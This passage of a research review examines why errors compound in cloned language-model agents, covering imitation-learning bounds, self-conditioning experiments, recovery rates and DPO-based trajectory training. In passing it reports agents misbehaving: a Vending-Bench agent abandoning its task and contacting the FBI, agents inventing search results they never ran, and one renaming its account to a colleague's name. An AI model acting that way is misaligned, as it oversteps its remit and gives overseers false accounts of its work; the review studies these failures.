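Part of the contrast with the quadratic bound comes from how the two results count losses. Ross and Bagnell count a loss of up to one point for every bad step, so a failed attempt can lose $T$ points. In WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, the maximum score for a whole attempt is one point, so an agent's expected loss relative to the expert is at most the probability that it ever departs from the expert. That probability is at most $T\varepsilon$, which is 0.5 in the running example, however badly the agent behaves after departing.

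A demonstration of 50 steps contains 50 of the expert's decisions, and if one policy handles all the steps, it can learn from every one of them. Under the theorem's conditions, the error rate per step therefore falls as the demonstrations get longer, and $T\varepsilon$ stays about the same. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit version of the bound, which implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the cloned policy's chance of ever departing from such an expert is at most $2\ln(B/\delta)/N$. With $B = 10^6$ candidate policies, $N = 1{,}000$ demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, that chance is at most 3.4%, whether the task has 5 steps or 500.

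The conditions are fairly demanding:

- Training uses the log loss, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action.
- The expert's policy is one of the candidates, so perfect imitation is possible.
- The total reward doesn't grow with the length of the task. If it does, as when each step earns a point, the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, though still not to $T^2$.
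- The effective number of candidates doesn't grow with length either, as it would if the agent had a separate policy for each step.
- The agent faces new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the demonstrations.

If the expert's actions vary at random, Rohatgi and colleagues give a weaker bound, in which the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ instead of $1/N$.

SFT of language-model agents meets some of these conditions. It uses the log loss, one network chooses every action, and the usual test environments cap the reward. The number of candidate policies is a bigger difficulty. If every possible setting of a model with seven billion 16-bit parameters counts as a candidate, $\log B$ is about 78 billion. With a few thousand demonstrations, the formula's upper limit on the departure probability is then far above 1, so it rules nothing out. Fine-tuning a pretrained model probably searches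 a much smaller set of policies, but the theorem doesn't give its size. The theorem explains how the horizon can stop mattering, but doesn't show that it has for any particular agent.

### What happens when the conditions fail

The condition that the expert be among the candidates is doubtful for many agents. Song and colleagues trained much smaller models on GPT-4's trajectories, and a small model may be unable to reproduce a large one's behaviour. An expert program inside a simulator may also have access to the location of an object that the agent hasn't yet looked for. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives the example of a robot that can't copy a human demonstrator exactly because its body is different.

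Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the dependence on length returns in such cases. They use the squared Hellinger distance to measure how far a model's distribution over whole sequences is from the expert's, with 0 meaning the two are identical. Even when some available model is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert, training with the log loss can return one at a distance of about $T\varepsilon^2$. If the best available model is at a distance of 0.001, training over 100 steps could return one at about 0.1, ignoring constants. The square root of this distance limits the loss of reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the maximum guaranteed by the bound rises from about 0.03 to 0.32.

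More careful training can avoid even worse outcomes, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step has this dependence on length, including those used in online imitation. An estimator without this dependence exists in principle but is impractical to compute. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can bring the dependence close to zero in general, even for a simple class of models.

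These results also apply to ordinary text generation, with tokens in place of steps, so they bear on LeCun's argument that an autoregressive model's chance of staying correct falls exponentially with length. A model that can represent its training distribution, and has enough long sequences to learn from, can have a lower error rate per token on longer texts, so its chance of staying correct need not fall exponentially. If the model can't represent the distribution, a similar decline can return.

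Li and Zhang's objection to the case for cloning concerns the price of data. Foster and colleagues had shown that when one counts whole labelled trajectories, no interactive method can beat cloning in general. An expert who corrects an agent doesn't have to label whole trajectories, though. In Li and Zhang's variant of DAgger, the agent runs its current policy, the expert labels one state picked at random from the attempt, and the policy updates at once. Let each such label cost $C$ times as much as one step of an ordinary demonstration. Ignoring constants, the new method has the better guarantee if:

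$$C < \frac{R}{u}$$

If a task has 50 steps worth one point each, and the expert can repair any mistake while losing two points, interactive labels are worth buying at up to 25 times the price of demonstrated steps. The method suits WebShop poorly because one wrong purchase can lose the entire reward, so $u$ equals $R$ and the guaranteed advantage disappears. Li and Zhang tested the method on four simulated robot-control tasks of 1,000 steps each. On several of them, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labelled states, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

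Swamy (2026) makes a stronger case for interaction in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, proving that offline imitation methods face fundamental barriers to preventing compounding errors and that interactive methods can prevent them under certain structural conditions. The interaction doesn't have to involve an expert. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the agent infers a reward from the demonstrations and then practises in the environment to earn it. Yet in one set of simulated control tasks in Swamy's experiments, cloning solved every task once it had 25 demonstrations, and the other methods were better only with less data. These results are compatible with the theory because the barriers apply to the worst case, and on many tasks the cloned policy may rarely depart from the expert's behaviour.

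### Language models in unfamiliar histories

Work on language-model agents has adopted the quadratic argument. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* applies it to cloned web agents, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) uses it to motivate training on states the student itself reaches. Both present quadratic growth as possible, but the inference that it actually happens is less secure for language models than for the car.

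The car's images are roughly the same from lap to lap. A language-model agent's state is its whole history, so almost every state is new, even when the agent has made no mistakes. A new shopping request makes every later state new, yet cloned agents complete many WebShop requests that were not in their training data. A new history is therefore dangerous only if the model fails to continue sensibly from it, which depends on what the model has generalised from its demonstrations and pretraining text.

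In the two-button game, an agent given the whole history could instead learn to press 1 whenever the number of 1s shown so far is odd. This rule fits the expert's data as well as the first rule, but it ignores the agent's own presses, so a slip at step 2 has no effect on step 3. Two agents with identical scores on the demonstrations could therefore differ greatly in how their errors compound, and no amount of error-free data from the expert would distinguish them.

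A shopping agent can face the same ambiguity. If the expert nearly always opens a suitable product, its trajectories are about equally consistent with "buy the product that is open" and "buy the product if it matches the request". After a wrong click, an agent that learned the first rule buys the wrong product, while one that learned the second goes back. Demonstrations in which the expert errs and then recovers would help distinguish the two rules, so an imperfect expert can teach an agent more than a perfect one.

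A pretrained model has read a great deal of text in which people notice and correct mistakes, so a cloned agent built on one doesn't simply act at random once it leaves its training data. Its failures tend to have a pattern. The web agent in HORIZON kept repeating a click that had failed, and the shopping agent that overlooked the "3pcs" option then bought the product as usual. Both were following a habit that would have suited a slightly different situation.

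How much these habits matter depends on the error rate after the first mistake. The quadratic proof sets it to 100%. Suppose instead that an agent has a 1% chance of erring at each step until its first mistake and some other fixed chance from then on. Over 50 steps, the expected number of mistakes is:

| Error rate after the first mistake | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
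| 100% | 10.9 |

At 5%, the agent is five times as error-prone after a mistake and still makes fewer than twice as many mistakes overall.

There is direct evidence that cloned language-model agents drift away from their teachers. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, a 2025 paper, compares two coding agents, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose trajectories they had learned to imitate. A separate model converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content. The distance between the students' histories and the expert's grew over the course of the trajectories. This distance alone doesn't show how often the students make mistakes in unfamiliar histories, since histories can differ just because one agent opens files in another order.

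The distinction matters for preference training because a method can reduce the number of mistakes in two ways. The agent in the table with a 20% error rate after its first mistake makes 2.5 mistakes per attempt. If training halves either the error rate before the first mistake or the error rate after it, that number falls to about 1.4. The agent has become better at dealing with its own mistakes only if the second rate falls, so counting mistakes over whole attempts isn't enough to show that improvement.

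## How an agent's earlier mistakes affect its later steps

The cleanest measurement of how a language model performs after its own mistakes comes from a task that requires no planning or recall of facts.

### A running sum with planted mistakes

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and states the new total. The model is given both the knowledge it needs (the dictionary) and the plan (the sequence of words), so any error is a failure of execution.

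The models first answered directly, without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its attempts. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the attempts went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong. An earlier mistake therefore doesn't make later turns count as wrong, so the decline means that the updates themselves got less accurate.

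A model's accuracy may fall during a long task for two reasons. Models often do worse when they have more text to read, whatever it contains, and they may also make more mistakes because their context contains their own earlier ones, which is called self-conditioning. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was equally long at every error rate, so length can't explain differences between error rates. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

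Larger models were more accurate over long histories, but not when those histories contained errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and another model with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but lost accuracy as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, and a history full of wrong sums is one such pattern.

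The experiment shows that mistakes cause further mistakes, but this alone does not show that they cause tasks to fail. Self-conditioning starts only after an agent's first mistake, so it cannot affect the result if a single mistake fails the task, as in the count of flawless attempts above. It can change the outcome only when the agent could still have succeeded after that mistake, which is possible in many agent tasks.

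### Does thinking remove the effect?

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with thinking enabled on Qwen3 models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have optimised these models for correct answers instead of likely continuations. The reasoning from earlier turns is also absent from the context, which may make the model work on each turn afresh. The reasoning traces did not refer to the earlier answers.

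Prompting was a less effective remedy. Models prompted to reason step by step still self-conditioned. Telling models to recheck their total at every turn helped the Gemma3 family early on, but the rechecking used up the context window, and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from it and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

Thinking doesn't protect models from every kind of mistake in the context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions and told them to verify each solution before writing their own. On ten hard problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, Qwen3-32B was right 65% of the time without a wrong solution, 41% with one and 30% with two. Qwen3-8B went from 56% to 31% and 21%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy.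 The strongest models lost much less accuracy, and GPT-5 went from 89% to 88% and 86% on the same problems.

The wrong solutions came from a few of the better open models, so a model wasn't always reading its own errors. More importantly, the two tasks differ in how easily a model can ignore the earlier text. In the running sum, the dictionary and all the earlier words are still in the context, so a thinking model can work out the total without using its previous answers. In the mathematics test, the wrong solution is for the same problem the model has to solve. An agent often can't ignore its past either, because its earlier actions have changed the environment. The result for Qwen3 therefore doesn't show that thinking agents are unaffected by their earlier mistakes.

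### Agents that repeat themselves

Sinha and colleagues read through an existing collection of failed agent trajectories with notes on what went wrong. From the notes, they estimated that in roughly 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA (a set of questions for general-purpose assistants), the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until it failed. One WebShop agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

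Sinha and colleagues describe these failures only as similar to self-conditioning, and warn that judging whether a step is correct in such environments is subjective. The percentages are shares of failures, not of all attempts. Nobody tested whether these agents would have done better with a corrected history, and an agent that knows no better action might repeat itself even then.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending-machine business for up to 2,000 messages, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging a final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that went wrong, typically after the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived on the morning of its expected date, when it was due later that day. Restocking the machine then failed, and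 instead of waiting, the agent strayed from the task. In one run Sonnet decided to close the business, and when the daily fee continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI.

The run that most resembled self-conditioning involved o3-mini. The agent began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which has no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. Each message added another example of the wrong format to its history. Agents rarely recovered. In one recovery, an agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, but hundreds of messages later it inferred from the date on an old email that its products had arrived, and it resumed selling them.

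Filling the context window doesn't explain these breakdowns. The agents saw only the last 30,000 tokens, and Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after that window filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

### Mittal's measurements

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models, mostly from 2024, on four tasks in which a simulator can check every answer exactly, and analysed 10,664 trajectories. In three of the tasks, the model works through a series of instructions that update account balances, reassign a variable or edit a string. In the fourth, the agent uses a tool to follow a hidden chain and has to inspect each link to find the next.

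On the chain task, Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four links, but its success rate was 87% with eight and 13% with sixteen. If the risk of failure per link had stayed constant from eight links to sixteen, the rate with sixteen would have been about 76%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% with eight links to zero with sixteen, where a constant risk would have given 45%. The observed rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on 15 attempts, but drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

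In the study's longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal concludes that the risk of error rises as a run goes on, but these figures are weaker support for that conclusion than the running sum. In the string-editing task, one misapplied edit makes every later step invalid, however well the model works afterwards. If the other tasks are scored in the same way, a single early mistake would lower accuracy in the last third without causing any further mistakes.

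Mittal nevertheless describes the overall decline as geometric, meaning that it follows $p^n$. That curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it was compared only with a straight line and a sudden threshold, not with a curve in which risk rises gradually.

The study's projections for well-known benchmarks don't follow from its figures. From an average step reliability of 0.61, Mittal projects a success rate of 0.42 on tasks of 8 steps and 0.24 on tasks of 100. But $0.61^8$ is about 0.02, and $0.61^{100}$ is effectively zero. Projecting each model and task separately and averaging the results could give numbers like Mittal's, because a few nearly perfect combinations would raise the average. But Mittal doesn't describe that calculation, and the projections shouldn't be used as estimates of how agents perform on those benchmarks.

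### What a shorter context removes

If old mistakes in the context do harm, hiding them should help, but two studies that limited how much history the model could see got opposite results. Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns, and the smaller the window, the longer the model kept going. Mittal combined a limited window with a carried-over state, and success was lower than with the full history at every task length. Each doubling of the number of steps halved the odds of success with the window, but reduced them by only about a third with the full history.

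In the running-sum task, the next total depends only on the latest total, the new word and the dictionary. A context window that drops older turns but keeps the latest one therefore removes earlier answers, some of them wrong, without removing anything needed for the next total. It also shortens the text. Smaller models handle long text badly even when it contains no mistakes, so not all of the gain is evidence of self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely.

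Mittal's window removed earlier instructions and the agent's own working. An agent tracking several account balances may have to report one that last changed many steps ago. It can reconstruct that balance from the full history, but with the window it has to rely on the state carried over. If that state is wrong or incomplete, the agent no longer has the information to correct it.

In a long counting task described in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the model's counter follows whatever value appears in its own history, so a corrupted value persists until a message from outside the model supplies the right one. No counter errors occurred when the exact value was given before every message, but giving it once did not reliably keep the counter correct. Those exact values came from outside the model, whereas an agent that writes its own summary may copy the mistake into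 it.

Mittal takes the harm done by the window as evidence that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. But the window removed information as well as shortening the context, so the comparison can't separate the two. In a more useful comparison, Mittal gave the model all the instructions in a single turn. Success started lower but declined at about the same rate as with one instruction per turn. A single turn has no earlier answers for the model to imitate, so self-conditioning on previous turns probably isn't the main cause of the decline in these tasks.

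In a third case, Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini agents did worse with a context window of 60,000 tokens than with a smaller one. This is weak evidence, because each setting had five runs and the results were very uneven. The agents could also keep notes in a scratchpad and databases, and look up their stock and bank balance at any time, so the message history wasn't their only record of the business.

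Removing errors from an agent's history can also make that history misrepresent the world. Suppose a shopping agent has ordered the wrong item and someone deletes that step from its history. The order still exists, but the agent has no record of anything to cancel. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiments establishing self-conditioning used altered histories without an environment. It also describes a related experiment in which an agent that retried with the failed step deleted from its context repeated the failed call most often and was no more successful. Keeping a failed action in the history can encourage an agent to repeat it, but deleting it removes the agent's evidence that the action failed.

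### How often agents recover

In ordinary runs, agents err more often right after a wrong step than after a correct one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software-engineering agents erred on 40.4% of steps immediately following a wrong step and 3.0% of those following a correct one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Of the runs that contained a mistake, 69.5% failed to solve the task.

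Errors can cluster this much without the run collapsing. If an agent's risk of error depended only on whether its last step was wrong, a software agent's streaks of wrong steps would last 1.7 steps on average, and in the long run 4.8% of its steps would be wrong instead of 3.0%. The computer-use agents' streaks would average 2.4 steps, with 11% of steps wrong. Real runs can be worse if a mistake affects more than the next step. However, some of the clustering comes from hard tasks, which produce more errors at every step, rather than from earlier mistakes.

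Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, compared the task state implied by an agent's behaviour with the true state. They also found that errors came in clusters, but their spread stayed bounded. In ALFWorld, agents with a false picture of the situation had no strong tendency to keep it. The errors of most agents in these studies therefore seem to fall between independent errors and the worst case of the quadratic proof.

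In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) counted errors and recoveries separately before introducing their own training method. They ran Qwen3-8B on the multi-turn part of BFCL-v3, which tests calls to simulated software services, and on τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked each error and judged whether the agent later corrected it.

| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench | Overall |
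|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with at least one error | 79.4% | 96.0% | 83.7% |
| Steps that contained an error | 16.3% | 28.7% | 19.5% |
| Erroneous steps later corrected | 19.2% | 17.5% | 18.7% |
| Attempts with errors in which the agent corrected all of them | 18.0% | 3.4% | 14.2% |

The agent corrected a similar share of its errors on both benchmarks, but it corrected all of them far less often on τ²-Bench, where it made more errors.

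Many of these errors can't have been fatal. On τ²-Bench, the model avoided or corrected every error in only about 7% of attempts, yet its benchmark score was 33.6%. Most of its successes must therefore have contained an error that the judge marked as uncorrected. Either the error didn't affect the result or the judge was too strict. Recovery rates of this kind give some indication of an agent's habits, but they can't simply replace the fatal risk in $p^n$.

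An agent can become more successful while hardly getting any better at recovering from its mistakes. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B made fewer errors but corrected about the same share of them. ReflectPO, which gives the agent practice at continuing from its own mistakes, raised that share by a further 2.5 percentage points.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) found that, among 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. Partial recovery was therefore associated with no higher completion rate than no recovery. Task difficulty may explain part of the gap between full recovery and the other two groups, since errors on easier tasks are easier to repair. The paper also found that agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same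 type as an earlier one, compared with 47.5% of those of a different type. An earlier error may sometimes help an agent if the history also shows how the agent recovered from it.

### Where errors enter failed runs

An error can do most of its damage long before anyone notices it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited for a reply. It was still reporting that it was waiting when the run ended 81 turns later. In those turns it never checked whether its message had reached the right person, though it made no new kind of mistake.

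Wang and colleagues traced the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median origin was 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of the runs, the origin was a bad decision made with adequate information, and in 26% an agent had made something up, such as the result of a search it never performed. In 68 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure. No agent mentioned that evidence in 41 of those runs, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on as before.

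Agents often tried to respond to an error, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed it. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the error.

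These figures come only from failed runs, and for each run Wang and colleagues recorded the earliest error that contributed to the final failure. Such a sample would almost never include an error that an agent fully repaired, so the absence of successful repairs is weak evidence about how often agents recover in general. The annotator was a language model, Claude. In 59% of the 88 runs where a comparison was possible, Claude placed the earliest error within one step of the decisive mistake that people had marked. Where they differed, Claude usually placed it earlier.

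### Rising error rates and falling hazards

Accuracy falls during an attempt in the running sum, and Mittal's data point the same way, but METR's pooled results show a hazard that declines with task length. The results differ partly because a hazard covers only attempts that haven't yet failed, while turn accuracy in the running sum also covers attempts that have already gone wrong, which self-conditioning makes worse.

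The rest can come from pooling easy tasks with hard ones, which can make the average risk fall even when the risk rises on every task. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 1% risk of a fatal error at each of the first ten steps and 2% at each step after that. On the hard half, the risks are 20% and 30%. The average risk at step 1 is 10.5%. By step 11, about nine in ten surviving attempts are on easy tasks, so the average risk among the survivors is only 5.0%.

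Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind METR fits can't rule out a rise in the risk of failure per minute as a task goes on, however precise the data. Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. If the risk per minute is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the risk rises during the task, two one-hour successes are more likely than one two-hour success, because the second hour of the longer task is riskier than the first. A single task with the same chance of success as the two one-hour runs would then be shorter than two hours. This method also works for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length.

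Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs. For the strongest models, succeeding twice at a task was typically as likely as succeeding once at a task about 1.3 times as long in METR's first data release, and about 1.4 times as long in the second. A constant risk would give a factor of 2, and a falling risk would give a larger one. Because runs can fail together for a shared reason, such as a technical fault, Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. All five of the strongest models in the first release still had factors reliably below 2, as did three of the five in the second release that allowed the comparison. No model in either release showed reliable evidence of a falling risk.

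The evidence for a rising risk is weaker than these counts suggest. In the second release, that evidence disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If two-hour tasks are more than twice as hard for an agent, the test would give the same result even if the agent never became less reliable as it worked. METR's data contain no task at more than one length, so they can't show which explanation is correct.

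## Training on pairs of whole trajectories with DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues designed DPO for single responses to a prompt, such as summaries and chat replies (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). In 2024, Song and colleagues applied the same loss to whole agent trajectories.

### Deriving the loss for a single response

Before DPO, training on preferences usually took two stages. A reward model learned to score responses from people's comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to earn high scores. The second stage maximises

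$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

averaged over prompts. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the frozen reference policy. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and is zero when the two policies are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards responses that the reward model scores badly, or collapse onto a single high-scoring response.

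This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a given prompt, the objective equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the first is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the solution.

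Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0.5. The solution makes the better response 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 0.5$, and 148 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

Nobody can add up all possible responses, so the formula is of little direct use. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

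They then used the Bradley-Terry model, which relates rewards to comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ as

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the formula follows if the judge perceives each reward with independent random noise from the Gumbel distribution.

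Only the difference between the two rewards matters, and both contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$. That leaves $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two policies, which serves as an implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded preferences most probable. The loss is

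$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

with the average taken over the preference pairs. Because the policy itself supplies the implicit rewards, DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples during training.

### What one gradient step does

At the start, the policy equals the reference, both log-ratios are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. For one pair, a gradient step moves the parameters in the direction

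$$\beta\,\sigma\left(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\right)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

The terms in the bracket push the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with equal weight. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front starts at 0.5, then approaches 1 if the implicit rewards rank the pair incorrectly and 0 once they rank it correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

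The factor never reaches zero, so training on a pair with a fixed winner keeps widening the margin. *IPO*, a 2024 variant, limits the margin with a squared loss, according to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026).

### How ETO applies DPO to agents

Song and colleagues call their method Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization, or ETO. The task instruction $u$ takes the place of the prompt, and a trajectory $e$ takes the place of the response. A trajectory's probability is the product of its action probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over steps:

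$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(e \mid u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e \mid u)} = \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Observations don't appear in the sum because the environment produces them. Shi and colleagues argue that the derivation doesn't carry over to many turns, because the partition function then depends on the state.

ETO starts from the SFT agent. In each round, it pairs the agent's attempts with the expert's trajectories for the same tasks, marks the higher-scoring trajectory in each pair as preferred, and discards ties. It then trains the agent on these pairs with DPO for three epochs, using a frozen copy of the agent from the start of the round as the reference policy. The updated agent makes the attempts for the next round.

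The preferred trajectory is usually the expert's, but the agent's can sometimes score higher on WebShop, where expert trajectories needed a reward of only 0.7. The rewards determine only which trajectory is preferred, so the training labels are the same whether the other scored 0.9 or 0.

With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the base model, Song and colleagues reported these average rewards, multiplied by 100:

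| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT with the agent's own successes added | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO's largest gain over SFT was 12 points, on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks. On ALFWorld, it solved 12 more of the 140 seen tasks and 7 more of the 134 unseen ones, differences small enough that chance could account for much of them. With two other base models, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, ETO beat SFT by 3.3 to 11.0 points on WebShop and ScienceWorld.

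The method in the second row of the table also lets the agent explore but trains only on successful trajectories, so ETO's lead over it suggests that learning from failed trajectories helped. The PPO results are much less informative about online reinforcement learning in general. PPO cut the success rate on seen ALFWorld tasks from 60.0% to 22.1%, which Song and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

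On WebShop and ScienceWorld, performance rose for two rounds of ETO and then declined. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the second and third left the agent worse than after SFT. Song and colleagues attribute these declines to overfitting, since every round uses the same tasks and expert trajectories. ETO also depended on a competent starting agent. Without SFT on expert trajectories first, it lowered the model's WebShop score from 17.9 to 12.5.

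### Reasons to expect less compounding

SFT never trains an agent on the histories that follow its own mistakes, but ETO's rejected trajectories contain many such histories. In one ScienceWorld test, the SFT agent had to find an animal. It looked around the living room, saw none, looked around the same room again and then selected a finger painting, even though it had written in its reasoning that the painting wasn't the target. If this run were a rejected trajectory, DPO would make the repeated look and the wrong selection less likely after the same histories.

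Training a model to imitate good examples can also make bad ones more likely. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on its own correct solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The log-probability of its incorrect solutions also rose, and stayed close to that of the correct ones. Training on both correct and incorrect solutions with a version of DPO widened the gap. Test accuracy was then 73.1%, compared with 65.2% after SFT on the correct solutions alone.

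Another argument for DPO on whole trajectories is that its labels are based on rewards that reflect the combined effect of all the actions, so a slip that the agent repairs need not count against the trajectory. SFT, by contrast, penalises every departure from the expert's text, even a harmless change of wording. If an early action often leads to failure much later, it will appear repeatedly in rejected trajectories, and DPO can make it rarer without anyone having to identify it.

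ETO's way of making pairs weakens this last argument. If an agent makes a mistake, recovers and earns full reward, its trajectory earns the same reward as a perfect expert trajectory, so ETO discards the pair. The training data therefore contain many of the agent's failures but few of its successful recoveries. In the states that follow a mistake, DPO mostly lowers the probability of what the agent did and shifts it to other actions, which may be no better.

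### One label for many steps

Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, object that trajectory-level DPO gives every action in a run the same supervision, regardless of what it contributed. Song and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in ETO, which treats the agent as wrong from its first action.

The exception is when both trajectories begin with the same action in the same state, because its log-ratio then appears in both sums and cancels. Suppose the two hair-treatment purchases formed a pair. Both agents begin with the same reasoning and the same search, so the terms for that step cancel. Both then open the same product, but they write different reasoning before the click, so the terms no longer cancel. DPO makes the successful agent's reasoning and click more likely and the other agent's less likely, even though both clicks were equally correct.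 This will often happen with agents that write out their reasoning, because their wording will differ before their actions do.

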